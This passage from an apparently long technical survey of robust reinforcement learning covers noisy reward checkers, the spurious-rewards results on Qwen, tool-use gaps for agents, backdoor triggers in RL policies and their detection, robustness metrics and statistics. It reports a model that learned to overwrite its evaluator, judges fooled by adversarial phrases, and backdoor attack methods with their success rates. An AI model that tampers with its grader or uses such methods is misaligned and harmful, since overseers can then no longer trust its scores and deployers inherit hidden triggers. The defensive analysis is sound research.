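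False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. In a code-generation experiment with $J=0.3$, accuracy was 14.6% with mostly false positives and 16.0% with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8% for an accurate checker. GRPO, the standard training algorithm, may partly explain this. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, a right answer should score about 3.3 above a wrong one. In a large group, 30% false positives reduce this gap to 1.4, while 30% false negatives reduce it only to 2.7. On easy prompts, false negatives reduce the gap more.

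### Correcting or replacing the checker

If both error rates are known, replacing each verdict $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r-\rho^+)/J$ corrects the average score. In the example, a pass then counts 1.29 and a fail −0.14, which restores the right average for both correct and incorrect answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a correction of this type and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. The second was more stable under heavy noise. A small model can estimate that rate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. When rejections depended on the answer's format, correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%, according to Gupta and Joshi, but with real checkers the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Either correction must come after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise undo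 it.

Neither correction has been shown to work against loopholes. Retraining a judge on the phrases that fooled it prevented all eight collapses in one experiment, but a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judge up to 31% of the time. The Go programs were similarly vulnerable to new adversaries. A builder should therefore score a sample of answers with a more reliable checker throughout training. If the training reward rises while this second score stalls or falls, the model has probably found a loophole.

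### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Random rewards have $J=0$, so the model should have learned nothing from them.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
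| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained on the random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues think training amplified Qwen's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Qwen's answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. But if those two accuracies had stayed the same, even a share of 100% would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, so about half of the gain from random rewards needs another explanation.

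In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the amplification to clipping, which in GRPO, as in PPO, limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but one with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002, so random updates could favour what the model already tends to write.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with the same model, and accuracy often improved when they switched it off. Accuracy also rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs, before training became unstable. They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their training signal. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the expected loss of signal is $n(G-n)/G$. With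 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct.

That formula gives the same 1.75 for a weak model with 2 correct answers. The expected loss also equals the entire signal that accurate rewards would have given, so the formula can explain why strong models are harmed less but not why they improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds a direct counterexample in which two versions of OLMo-2, trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, had different outcomes.

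A third explanation is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also found that the official chat format lowers Qwen's starting score, so part of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that the reported gains were measured from starting scores that were too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

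Chen and colleagues reject memorisation as the cause of the gains because a smaller Qwen model, which may also have been trained on the test, gained less. Their Llama model also improved, but there were signs that both its base model and its teacher had been trained on MATH-500, so this result does not rule out memorisation. The gains seem to depend on what a model learned earlier, and its family is only a rough guide to that. This also limits the evidence on checker errors, since Gupta and Joshi count 44 studies that used a Qwen model among the 46 that trained any model. Tests of a new reward should include a random-reward control, a second model family and problems written after the models' training data ended.

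### Agents that meet real tools

Agents usually train with simulated tools that are tidier than real ones. Liu and colleagues divide the resulting gap between simulation and reality into four parts and propose remedies from robotics.

| Part | In training | In use | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clean requests in English | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts | Vary wording, language and noise |
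| Action | A few distinct tools | Overlapping tools, misleading names | Add decoy tools; check each call before running it |
| Transition | Tools respond at once and in full | Timeouts, partial data | Make simulated tools fail at random |
| Reward | Only the right result counts | Delay and fees count too | Include both in the reward |

Their clearest measurements concern language. The table gives the share of wrong tool calls when only the language of the request changed.

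| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in the user's language where the tool expected English. If poor understanding were the main cause, Igbo would probably have had the most errors, because it has far less text to learn from than Chinese. English scores also didn't reliably predict scores in the other languages. GPT-5 made the most errors of the four models in English and the fewest in Chinese. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

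If a task needs five correct calls and errors are independent, GPT-5's rates imply a 48% chance of success in English and 19% in Chinese. Checking each value before the call runs and letting the agent correct it would address this directly.

Liu and colleagues report that changes to the reward conditions, such as hidden fees, cause the largest performance drops in tests of tool use. The grader can contribute to such drops if the agent has access to it. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which a model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Running the grader where the agent cannot access it prevents this. In a separate audit of tool-using agents, tightening the graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the rate of genuine success.

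## Checking for triggers planted during training

Suppose a contractor trains the delivery robot's policy, and an intruder on the contractor's computers makes the policy learn to stop whenever a particular sticker is in view. The robot still passes tests on a dry ramp, on a wet ramp and with a noisy camera, because none of them includes the sticker. The sticker is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. Ordinary corruption of a dataset tends to lower a policy's return, so a test can reveal it, but a backdoor attack is designed to leave the return intact when the trigger is absent.

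Testers are unlikely to come across a trigger by accident. A greyscale patch of 3 by 3 pixels has about $5\times10^{21}$ possible patterns, and the attacker needs only one. A trigger can also be a rare arrangement of ordinary objects, or a sequence of legal moves by an opponent.

### Two aims and the access they need

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, define the attacker's two aims. Let $\delta(s)$ be state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ the action the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ the policy with the backdoor, and $\pi$ a policy trained without interference. The attacker wants the first of these quantities close to 1 and the second close to 0:

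$$\mathbb E_s\big[\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))\big],\qquad \mathbb E_s\big|V^{\pi^+}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big|$$

Tests for planted triggers measure the attack's success when the trigger is present and the change in the policy's value in the ordinary environment. The attacker keeps this change small so that the owner deploys the policy.

An attacker who plants a trigger has to act during training, whereas an observation adversary attacks a finished policy. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has broken into the machine where training runs and can read and alter a small share of the recorded steps. SleeperNets alters observations and rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, also let the attacker falsify recorded actions, but keep every reward within its normal range. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors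 Meet Partial Observability*, used a printed patch on the floor as the trigger in tests on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range finder.

| Attack | Tested on | Share of steps altered | Success when triggered | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | Six simulated tasks, including driving, trading and games | As little as 0.0006% (trading) | 100% on all six | At least 96.5% of the normal return |
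| Adversarial inception | Seven simulated tasks | 0.1% to 10% | 100% on five, 93% on network defence, 62% on motorway merging | Little change |
| TurtleBot3, PPO | Real robot | 5% | 83.5% | Reached the goal in 89.1% of runs, against 91.1% normally |
| TurtleBot3, TRPO | Real robot | 5% | 76.3% | 90.7%, against 93.4% normally |

Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on hardware. SleeperNets worked in only 21.3% of trials on the PPO-trained robot, probably because the camera view and laser readings varied from run to run. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can change only the training images, but their experiment also changed how the policy was updated, which requires control over the training code. Fewer attackers could therefore carry out this attack than the description suggests.

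The results also show why a drop in ordinary performance is a weak warning sign. A tester would need about 3,500 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 91.1% and 89.1%. The tester would also need a clean policy for comparison, and two training runs without a planted trigger can easily differ by two points.

### Watching the policy while it runs

A trigger may be hard to notice in an image but still produce unusual activity inside the network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this in a grid world where the agent must cross a river of lava. Their trigger, lava squares arranged in a cross, made the agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the agent succeeded about 95% of the time, as did an agent trained without the backdoor.

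The detector needs no example of the trigger. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 ordinary episodes and calculates the range containing the middle 96% of each neuron's values. It raises an alarm if too many values in an episode fall outside their ranges. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and gave false alarms in 3% of the episodes without one.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of nine detectors and 80 alarm thresholds using episodes that contained the trigger, which a real defender would not have. The figures also come from one task and one trigger. Even at these rates, if the trigger appears in one episode in 1,000, only about 3% of alarms are real. An attacker might evade the detector by training the network to keep its activity normal, but Vyas and colleagues did not test this.

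Reading neurons requires access to the network. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, instead use only states and actions. They run the suspect policy for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. With a single reference step $z$ and a similarity $k$ between 0 and 1, the uncertainty about a new step $x$ is roughly

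$$1-k(x,z)^2$$

A step with similarity 0.95 to known behaviour scores 0.10, and one with similarity 0.2 scores 0.96. The model needs a whole episode to evaluate a step, so the method uses earlier episodes to fill in the steps that haven't happened yet.

Guo and Huang report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. Their method averaged 0.86 over seven games, both for patches in the image and for triggers formed by an opponent's moves. Against adversarial inception, it caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps in two Atari games and falsely flagged about 10% of ordinary steps. In a 200-step episode, that is about 20 false alarms, too many for a builder to stop the robot each time.

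They also tried to evade their own detector by choosing harmful actions that it scored as normal. The backdoor worked only when more than 40% of the training data was poisoned, and at that level ordinary performance fell and the harmful actions became detectable again. This is encouraging, but they tested only one way of adapting the attack, in two games. Strong sensor noise also made the detector much worse. Because the detector measures unfamiliarity, it could flag a wet ramp as well as a sticker.

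Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, measure how far the policy's action probabilities $p_k$ are from their usual mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$\frac12\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2$$

If an action normally has probability 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.9 adds 98 to the score. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores in clean runs, so about one ordinary step in 20 exceeds it. To limit false alarms, the method intervenes only after five such steps in a row. Half the time, it then replaces the policy's action with the most common action at that point in clean runs.

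This worked well in Atari games, but the replacement does not depend on the current state, so stopping or calling a person is safer for a robot that may be somewhere else at that moment. Yu and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep the score low, and they note that the usual values may need to be remeasured when the environment or the opponents change.

### Searching for the trigger

Before deployment, the builder can search for a trigger. For policies that take images as input, this means looking for a small patch that makes the policy fail in many states. For games, *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains an opponent to find moves that make the policy fail. If the builder finds a trigger, they can retrain the policy to act normally when it is present.

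The searches did only moderately well in Guo and Huang's tests. Neural Cleanse, a patch search from image classification, had an AUROC of 0.71, and PolicyCleanse had 0.72. Both fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when the backdoor was hard-coded, meaning that a line of ordinary code switched to a second, harmful policy when the trigger appeared. The searches improve a guess step by step, but a hard-coded switch gives no sign that a guess is getting closer.

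SHINE, a method designed for reinforcement learning, still scored 0.81 to 0.83 on hard-coded backdoors, but it can't be used to check any step until the episode is complete. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored, with 1 meaning all of it. SHINE's score fell from 1.07 on standard attacks to 0.72 on attacks that keep rewards normal, and the score of BIRD, a similar method, fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Triggers spread over several time steps also reduced both methods' scores.

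A negative result means only that the search found no trigger among the kinds it covered. If a tester tries 3,000 random patches and none has an effect, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one patch in 1,000 works. But that is almost no evidence about whether an attacker planted one particular pattern out of $5\times10^{21}$. A guided search covers more of the possible triggers, but it can get stuck, as some of the adversaries trained against KataGo did.

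A search report should therefore list the patch sizes and positions tried, any sequence lengths, the starting states and the computing time. The tester should also run the same search on policies known to contain backdoors. The TrojAI challenge, organised by the US agencies IARPA and NIST, used 300 models for this kind of test. If the search misses most known backdoors, finding nothing in a new policy is weak evidence that it has none.

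### Removing unusual directions from the observations

Bharti and colleagues proposed a filter in 2022 that needs neither the trigger nor any retraining. It collects clean observations, finds the directions in which they vary, and removes everything else from each new observation $o$. If the columns of $U$ are the directions it keeps, the policy receives

$$\hat o=UU^\top o$$

Suppose a robot has two speed sensors that always agree, so clean observations vary only along the direction $(1,1)$. If a trigger changes the reading $(3,3)$ to $(4,2)$, the filter restores $(3,3)$. If the trigger changes the reading to $(4,4)$ instead, the filter leaves it unchanged, because $(4,4)$ is a normal reading.

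If the trigger lies entirely in directions that clean observations do not use, and the defender has enough clean samples to find those directions, some setting of the filter is guaranteed to give both a high return and a low attack success rate. Many realistic triggers do not meet the first condition. In Breakout, Vyas and colleagues confirmed that the filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but the filter failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall, which looks like part of the game although the rules never produce it. Running the filter also took several days, longer than training the agent.

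An attacker who knows about the filter can also defeat it. In the game Q*bert, Rathbun and colleagues found that the filter reduced the success rate of adversarial inception to 18% when the trigger was simple. When the trigger was designed to survive the filter, no filter setting gave both a low attack success rate and a good return.

A filter's equivalent of a false alarm is damage to ordinary observations. Yu and colleagues found that the filter cut the Breakout return from 445 to 212 with no trigger present. In their timing test, they fitted it on ten episodes, or at most 20,000 observations, while Vyas and colleagues used 32,768 observations and preserved the return. Too few samples may therefore explain part of the damage.

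### Retraining on clean data

Further training in a clean environment may weaken a backdoor, but because the trigger never appears there, the training does not penalise the planted response. Yu and colleagues compared retraining with other defences. The table gives the average return in Breakout and the share of wins in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a two-player game where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent.

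| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Two-player, no trigger | Two-player, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 49% | 18% |
| Retraining | 435 | 309 | 37% | 28% |
| BIRD: search, then retraining | 478 | 404 | 44% | 44% |
| SHINE: search, then retraining | 506 | 571 | 48% | 47% |
| Filter | 212 | 221 | not tested | not tested |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 51% | 48% |

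Retraining alone restored much of the Breakout return but little of the two-player win rate. Without the trigger, the retrained policy was worse at the two-player game, and its Pong return fell from 16.9 to 7.1. Retraining worked better after a search had found the trigger. Breakout returns varied by more than 100 points between episodes, so the differences among the best scores mean little.

SHINE took nearly seven hours to search and retrain, and BIRD took about 80 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. This retraining would not remove a hard-coded backdoor, because the harmful code lies outside the weights that training changes.

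### Controlling who can alter the training

Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems, which are harder for an attacker to reach. This prevents the attack rather than detecting its result. Few people should be able to change the training data, reward function, code or saved weights, and every change should be logged. Other agents in the training environment should be treated with the same care, because Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 attack that enters through a pretrained agent without altering any observation or reward.

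Checking the range of rewards takes little computation. In Q*bert, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and an earlier attack produced values from −5 to 6. A rule that rejects impossible rewards catches these attacks without false alarms. Forcing rewards into their normal range also cut the success rate of SleeperNets to 1.5% on motorway merging. Adversarial inception passes the check because its false rewards stay within the possible range.

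Keeping a second copy of the data could expose both attacks, although neither paper tested this. Both attacks alter the stored data after an episode ends, so it would no longer match a copy that the simulator wrote elsewhere during the episode. If 0.3% of steps are altered, a random sample of 1,000 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.0006% are altered, the same chance requires about 500,000 steps, so it is better to compare every step automatically. The check fails if the attacker can change both copies, as an employee with full access could.

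### When someone else trained the policy

1. **Ask for the training code, data and access records.** If the budget allows, train a new policy from scratch on a system you control. This is the surest way to avoid a backdoor in the supplied weights, provided the code and data are clean.
2. **Load only the weights into your own code.** A hard-coded switch in the supplier's program then has no way in.
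3. **Record normal behaviour.** Run the policy in a clean environment and save its actions and, if possible, its internal activity. Include legitimate changes such as a wet ramp, so that they do not set off alarms later.
4. **List the triggers that someone could produce where the policy will work**, such as stickers, arrangements of objects or an opponent's moves. Search for them, and test the search on policies with known backdoors.
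5. **Monitor the policy in use.** Set the alarm threshold by how many false alarms the operators can handle, and decide in advance whether an alarm stops the robot or calls a person.
6. **Limit the damage separately.** A speed limit or an emergency stop outside the policy works whether or not any detector notices the trigger.
7. **Repeat the checks after every update**, because new weights can contain a new backdoor.

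## Measuring robustness

Each time the builder retrains the policy, someone has to decide whether the new version is more robust than the old one. Tests under several conditions give several scores, and the ranking can depend on how the builder combines them. Suppose two versions of the delivery robot's policy earn these average scores at four severity levels, the mildest of which is the nominal environment:

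| Policy | Nominal | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 70 | 55 |

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | A | B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 100 | 85 | Any effect of a shift |
| Mean over the four levels | 62.5 | 72.5 | Whether the policy fails completely at one level |
| Worst case | 20 | 55 | All other levels, and how often the worst one occurs |
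| Average of the worst half | 35 | 62.5 | Performance in the milder half |
| Share of nominal return kept at the severe level | 20% | 65% | Whether the nominal return was any good |

The average of the worst fraction is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) that EPOpt uses as a training objective.

A outperforms B only in the nominal environment, but it can still have the higher average if that environment gets enough weight. Counting the nominal level five times gives A an average of 81.25 and B an average of 78.75. If the other levels share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher average once the nominal level has more than 55% of the total weight. The weights should therefore reflect how often the robot will encounter each condition.

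If nobody knows these frequencies, the builder should at least avoid giving a factor more weight by accident, just because it has more tests. Chen and colleagues average first over the settings of each factor, then over the factors in a task, then over tasks. In a task with ten friction settings and two delay settings, friction gets half the weight under this rule, but five sixths in a plain average over all twelve settings.

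A severity curve, which plots the score against the size of the shift, needs no weights. The curves for A and B meet at the mild level, so B is the better choice if the robot will often meet harsher shifts. The shape of a curve depends on how the tester measures severity. In a reaching task, Chen and colleagues set motors to a tenth of their normal strength at the third level and to double strength at the fourth. This order is correct if severity is the absolute difference from normal strength, which is 0.9 for the weak motors and 1 for the strong ones. If severity is the ratio to normal strength, the weak motors are the larger shift, at tenfold against twofold, and a curve that rises at the fourth level might reflect only the ordering.

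The lowest score across test conditions overestimates a policy's worst-case performance if the test omits the most harmful condition, but it can also underestimate it because of noise. If a policy's true score is 50 in each of 20 conditions and every measurement has a standard error of 5, the lowest of the 20 readings will be about 41 on average. Rerunning the lowest-scoring condition with new random draws corrects the error from noise.

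A weak policy can look robust when robustness is measured as the share of training return it keeps after a shift. The published results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed include some from a driving simulator in which the weather changed after training. In the hardest weather, a method called DrQ lost about 40% of its training return and one called SRM lost about 51%. But SRM still earned 45 points and DrQ only 23, because DrQ had earned much less in training.

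A percentage also needs a meaningful zero. Chen and colleagues use a normalised score,

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return and the two anchors, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, are fixed for each task. In their pushing task, a random policy earns −146 and a trained one −24. A fall from −24 to −48 doubles the negative return, but the normalised score falls only from 100 to 80. The anchors matter when the tester averages over tasks. In one of Chen and colleagues' mazes, 100 is the most that the robot's speed allows, while in another it is what IQL earned, so a score of 90 is a greater achievement in the first maze.

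None of these scores measures whether the policy stayed within its safety limits. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer without straining its joints, and tested it in 14 conditions outside the training ranges. PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, about as often as SPiDR, but it exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84%. Testers should count the episodes that break a limit as well as averaging the cost. If nine episodes have a cost of 10 each and the tenth has a cost of 100, the average of 19 meets a limit of 20, even though the tenth episode's cost is five times the limit.

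### Policies that keep learning

If a policy keeps learning after the environment changes, its performance is a curve over time. Wibowo and colleagues reduce this curve to one number, the shift adaptation score. They first rescale performance to lie between 0 and 1. $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ are its averages over a period before the change and a period of length $H$ after it, and $Z_{\min}$ and $Z_{\text{end}}$ are its lowest and last values in the second period. The recovery time $T$ runs from the change until performance has passed its lowest point and reached a fixed target. It is 0 if the learner never needed to recover and $H$ if it did not reach the target. Then

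$$Z_{\text{final}}=Z_{\text{post}}+\frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}})$$

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\frac{T}{H}\,(1-Z_{\text{end}}+Z_{\min})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

Suppose a learner's success rate averages 0.9 before the change and 0.6 after it. The rate drops as low as 0.3, reaches the target halfway through the period and ends at 0.8. Then $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.69 and the score is 0.71.

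The first formula gives the learner that fell from 0.9 to 0.6 a higher $Z_{\text{final}}$ (0.69) than a learner that averaged 0.6 both before and after the change (0.60). The score therefore measures how well a learner does around the time of a change, and a builder who wants to know how much the change hurt performance has to report the drop separately.

Wibowo and colleagues applied the score to their grid experiment, in which policies had to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. Training ran for 400 episodes, and one component changed after episode 250. They compared DQN, PPO and A2C. A2C is an on-policy algorithm that, like PPO, trains a policy together with a critic. The table gives average scores over five runs.

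| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view shifted by one cell | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The obstacles began to move | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| The starting side changed | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| The policy's outputs became coarser | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The rewards changed | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN did best when the obstacles moved and worst when the starting side changed, whereas PPO did worst when the obstacles moved. The averages over the five changes (0.65 for DQN, 0.62 for A2C and 0.60 for PPO) hide nearly all of this. Several differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

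Recovery time, one part of the score, can be hard to interpret. The recovery target was a success rate of 0.90, but PPO averaged 0.73 before the change, so it had to do better than before to count as recovered. When its outputs became coarser, PPO's mean recovery time was 30 episodes. That mean could come from one run that never recovered, counted as 150 episodes, and four that needed no recovery, counted as zero. Reporting the share of runs that recovered would be clearer.

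Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate drop in success rate, from the last measurement before the change to the first one after it. But their success rates are moving averages over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change them by at most 0.02, and even a complete failure would cause only a small drop at first. Comparing the results with runs without the change is more informative. PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after its outputs became coarser, but it was even higher in the runs without the change.

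### Training runs are the sample

Training the same algorithm twice can produce policies of very different quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the causes, which include the initial weights, exploration, the order in which the learner replays stored data, and small differences in GPU arithmetic. A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs, each with its own random seed. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the standard error of the average score is

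$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 between training runs and 20 between episodes. Five runs with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 4.9. Testing each of the five policies for 1,000 episodes lowers it only to 4.5, but training 20 policies and testing each for 20 episodes lowers it to 2.4. A tester who treats the original 100 episodes as independent would report 2.2, less than half the true value. If the question is only whether one finished policy is fit for use, the episodes are the right sample, because variation between training runs doesn't affect that policy.

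Test episodes are more informative when they are paired, meaning that every policy faces the same starting states and random disturbances. If each policy's episode scores have a standard deviation of 20 and two policies' scores on paired episodes have a correlation of 0.8, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 13 with pairing and 28 without. Pairing does not reduce the variation between training runs.

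With few runs, different methods can give substantially different confidence intervals. Suppose five runs score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample, gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 60 to 80. The bootstrap draws five scores from these five with replacement, averages them, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. This gives a narrower interval of about 64 to 76.

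*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, and the t-distribution when the data fit its assumptions. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs, and that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs. It proposes a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each task and recomputes the average over all tasks. Chen and colleagues use this method with five runs per task. They use the same resampled runs for every test condition, because each run's trained policy is scored in all of them.

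The same 2021 paper favours the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores, because it takes fewer runs than the median to estimate precisely. But the lowest quarter often matters most for robustness. For example, a policy that scores 90 in three conditions and 0 in a fourth has an interquartile mean of 90.

Large benchmarks also produce differences by chance. If 100 comparisons involve no real difference, about five will still look significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of comparisons, which here requires 99.95% intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests either this correction or a limit on the share of false discoveries. Five runs are too few for a 99.95% bootstrap interval, which would stretch from the lowest score to the highest and could not extend further.

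### Keeping the comparison fair

Training saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and picking the best one after seeing the test results inflates the score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the highest score will be nearly 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues test the final checkpoint for nearly every method, but for RFQI they follow its original rule of using the best one. Choosing the checkpoint under separate validation conditions avoids this problem.

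**Held-out shifts.** Most methods in Chen and colleagues' main comparison train only on the nominal task, but their version of SAC with domain randomisation trains with gravity in the walking-robot simulations multiplied by 0.9 to 1.1. The mildest test level uses exactly 0.9 and 1.1, so a high score there for this method shows that the training worked, but not that the policy can handle a new condition. For their humanoid robot, they therefore divide the conditions into six inside the reference training ranges, eighteen at the edges and five beyond them.

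Corrupted rewards need a different test, because they cannot affect a policy that has stopped learning. The tester has to corrupt the rewards during training, then measure the policy's true return in the nominal environment and compare it with that of a policy trained on clean rewards. Because the two policies come from separate training runs, ordinary variation between runs can easily look like an effect of the corruption.

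When a robust method is compared with a pool of standard algorithms, its measured advantage includes any contribution from its base learner. Three offline methods in Chen and colleagues' library train on futures generated by a learned model. They scored 9.8 points above the average of six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9) above IQL, their base learner. Most of their advantage over the pool therefore came from IQL.

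A robust method and its baseline also need the same amount of training and tuning. Chen and colleagues kept the unequal training budgets of the original ATLA study, so ATLA's gain over PPO may come partly from longer training.

### Evaluating a policy from logs

In medicine or marketing, testing a poor policy can harm patients or drive customers away. If an earlier policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities, its log can show how a new policy would have done. The standard estimate is inverse-propensity weighting, which uses the records where the old policy happened to take the action that the new one would choose. Each of these records gets a weight $w_i$ equal to one over the probability with which the old policy took that action, and all other records get a weight of 0. With $r_i$ for the reward in record $i$, the estimate is

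$$\hat V=\frac{w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n}{n}$$

Suppose the delivery robot picked its doorstep messages at random for 1,000 deliveries and sent one of them with probability 0.1. It sent that message 100 times, and 80 customers came to the door. Each of these deliveries gets a weight of $1/0.1=10$, so the estimated success rate for always sending the message is $800/1000=0.8$. If the robot had happened to send it 110 times with 88 successes, the estimate would be 0.88, although the message succeeded at the same rate. Dividing by the sum of the weights, $1100$, instead of the number of deliveries gives $880/1100=0.8$.

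The estimate is valid only if the old policy gave every relevant action some probability and nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that future customers will respond as past ones did. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, drop this last assumption. They estimate the lowest value that the policy could have under any joint distribution of contexts and rewards within a Kullback-Leibler radius $\rho$ of the logged one. With the same weights $w_i$, this lowest value is estimated by

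$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i}-\alpha\rho\Big\}$$

This is the dual from the section on transition models, applied to weighted records.

For the message with a success rate of 0.8, a radius of about 0.105 lowers the guaranteed value to 0.6:

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}\approx0.105$$

The best $\alpha$ is about 1.02, and in the worst distribution each failure counts $e^{1/\alpha}\approx2.7$ times as much as a success. With 100 matching records, the standard error is 0.04 for the success rate and about 0.05 for the guaranteed value, so a cautious estimate of the guarantee is nearer 0.5 than 0.6.

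Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the radius. One is to measure how much existing groups differ. They used data from a 2006 Michigan experiment in which 180,002 voters received one of four letters or nothing, to see what raised turnout. They repeatedly split the cities at random into groups of 80% and 20% and estimated the distance between the groups. About 90% of the distances were below 0.2. The other is to treat robustness like insurance and limit how far the guaranteed value may fall below the ordinary one. For the message, a limit of 0.1 allows a radius of 0.028.

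One study trained small decision-tree policies on 100 of 101 cities and tested them on the remaining city, repeating this for every city. The reward was 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus a cost of 0.30 to 0.38 that depended on the action. The 5th percentile of reward across the cities was −0.110 for the ordinary policy and −0.068 for the robust policy with a radius of 0.4, while the average rewards were similar.

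Part of this gain may come from less noisy estimates rather than a better policy. The experiment sent nothing with probability 10/18 and each letter with probability 2/18, so a matching record counts 1.8 times if nothing was sent and 9 times if a letter was sent. Blanchet and colleagues' example tree for a radius of 0.4 sends nothing to most voters, so its estimates are less noisy, which alone would raise the lowest results. Repeating the test with equal numbers of matching records for both policies would show how much of the gain is real.

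### Longer sequences

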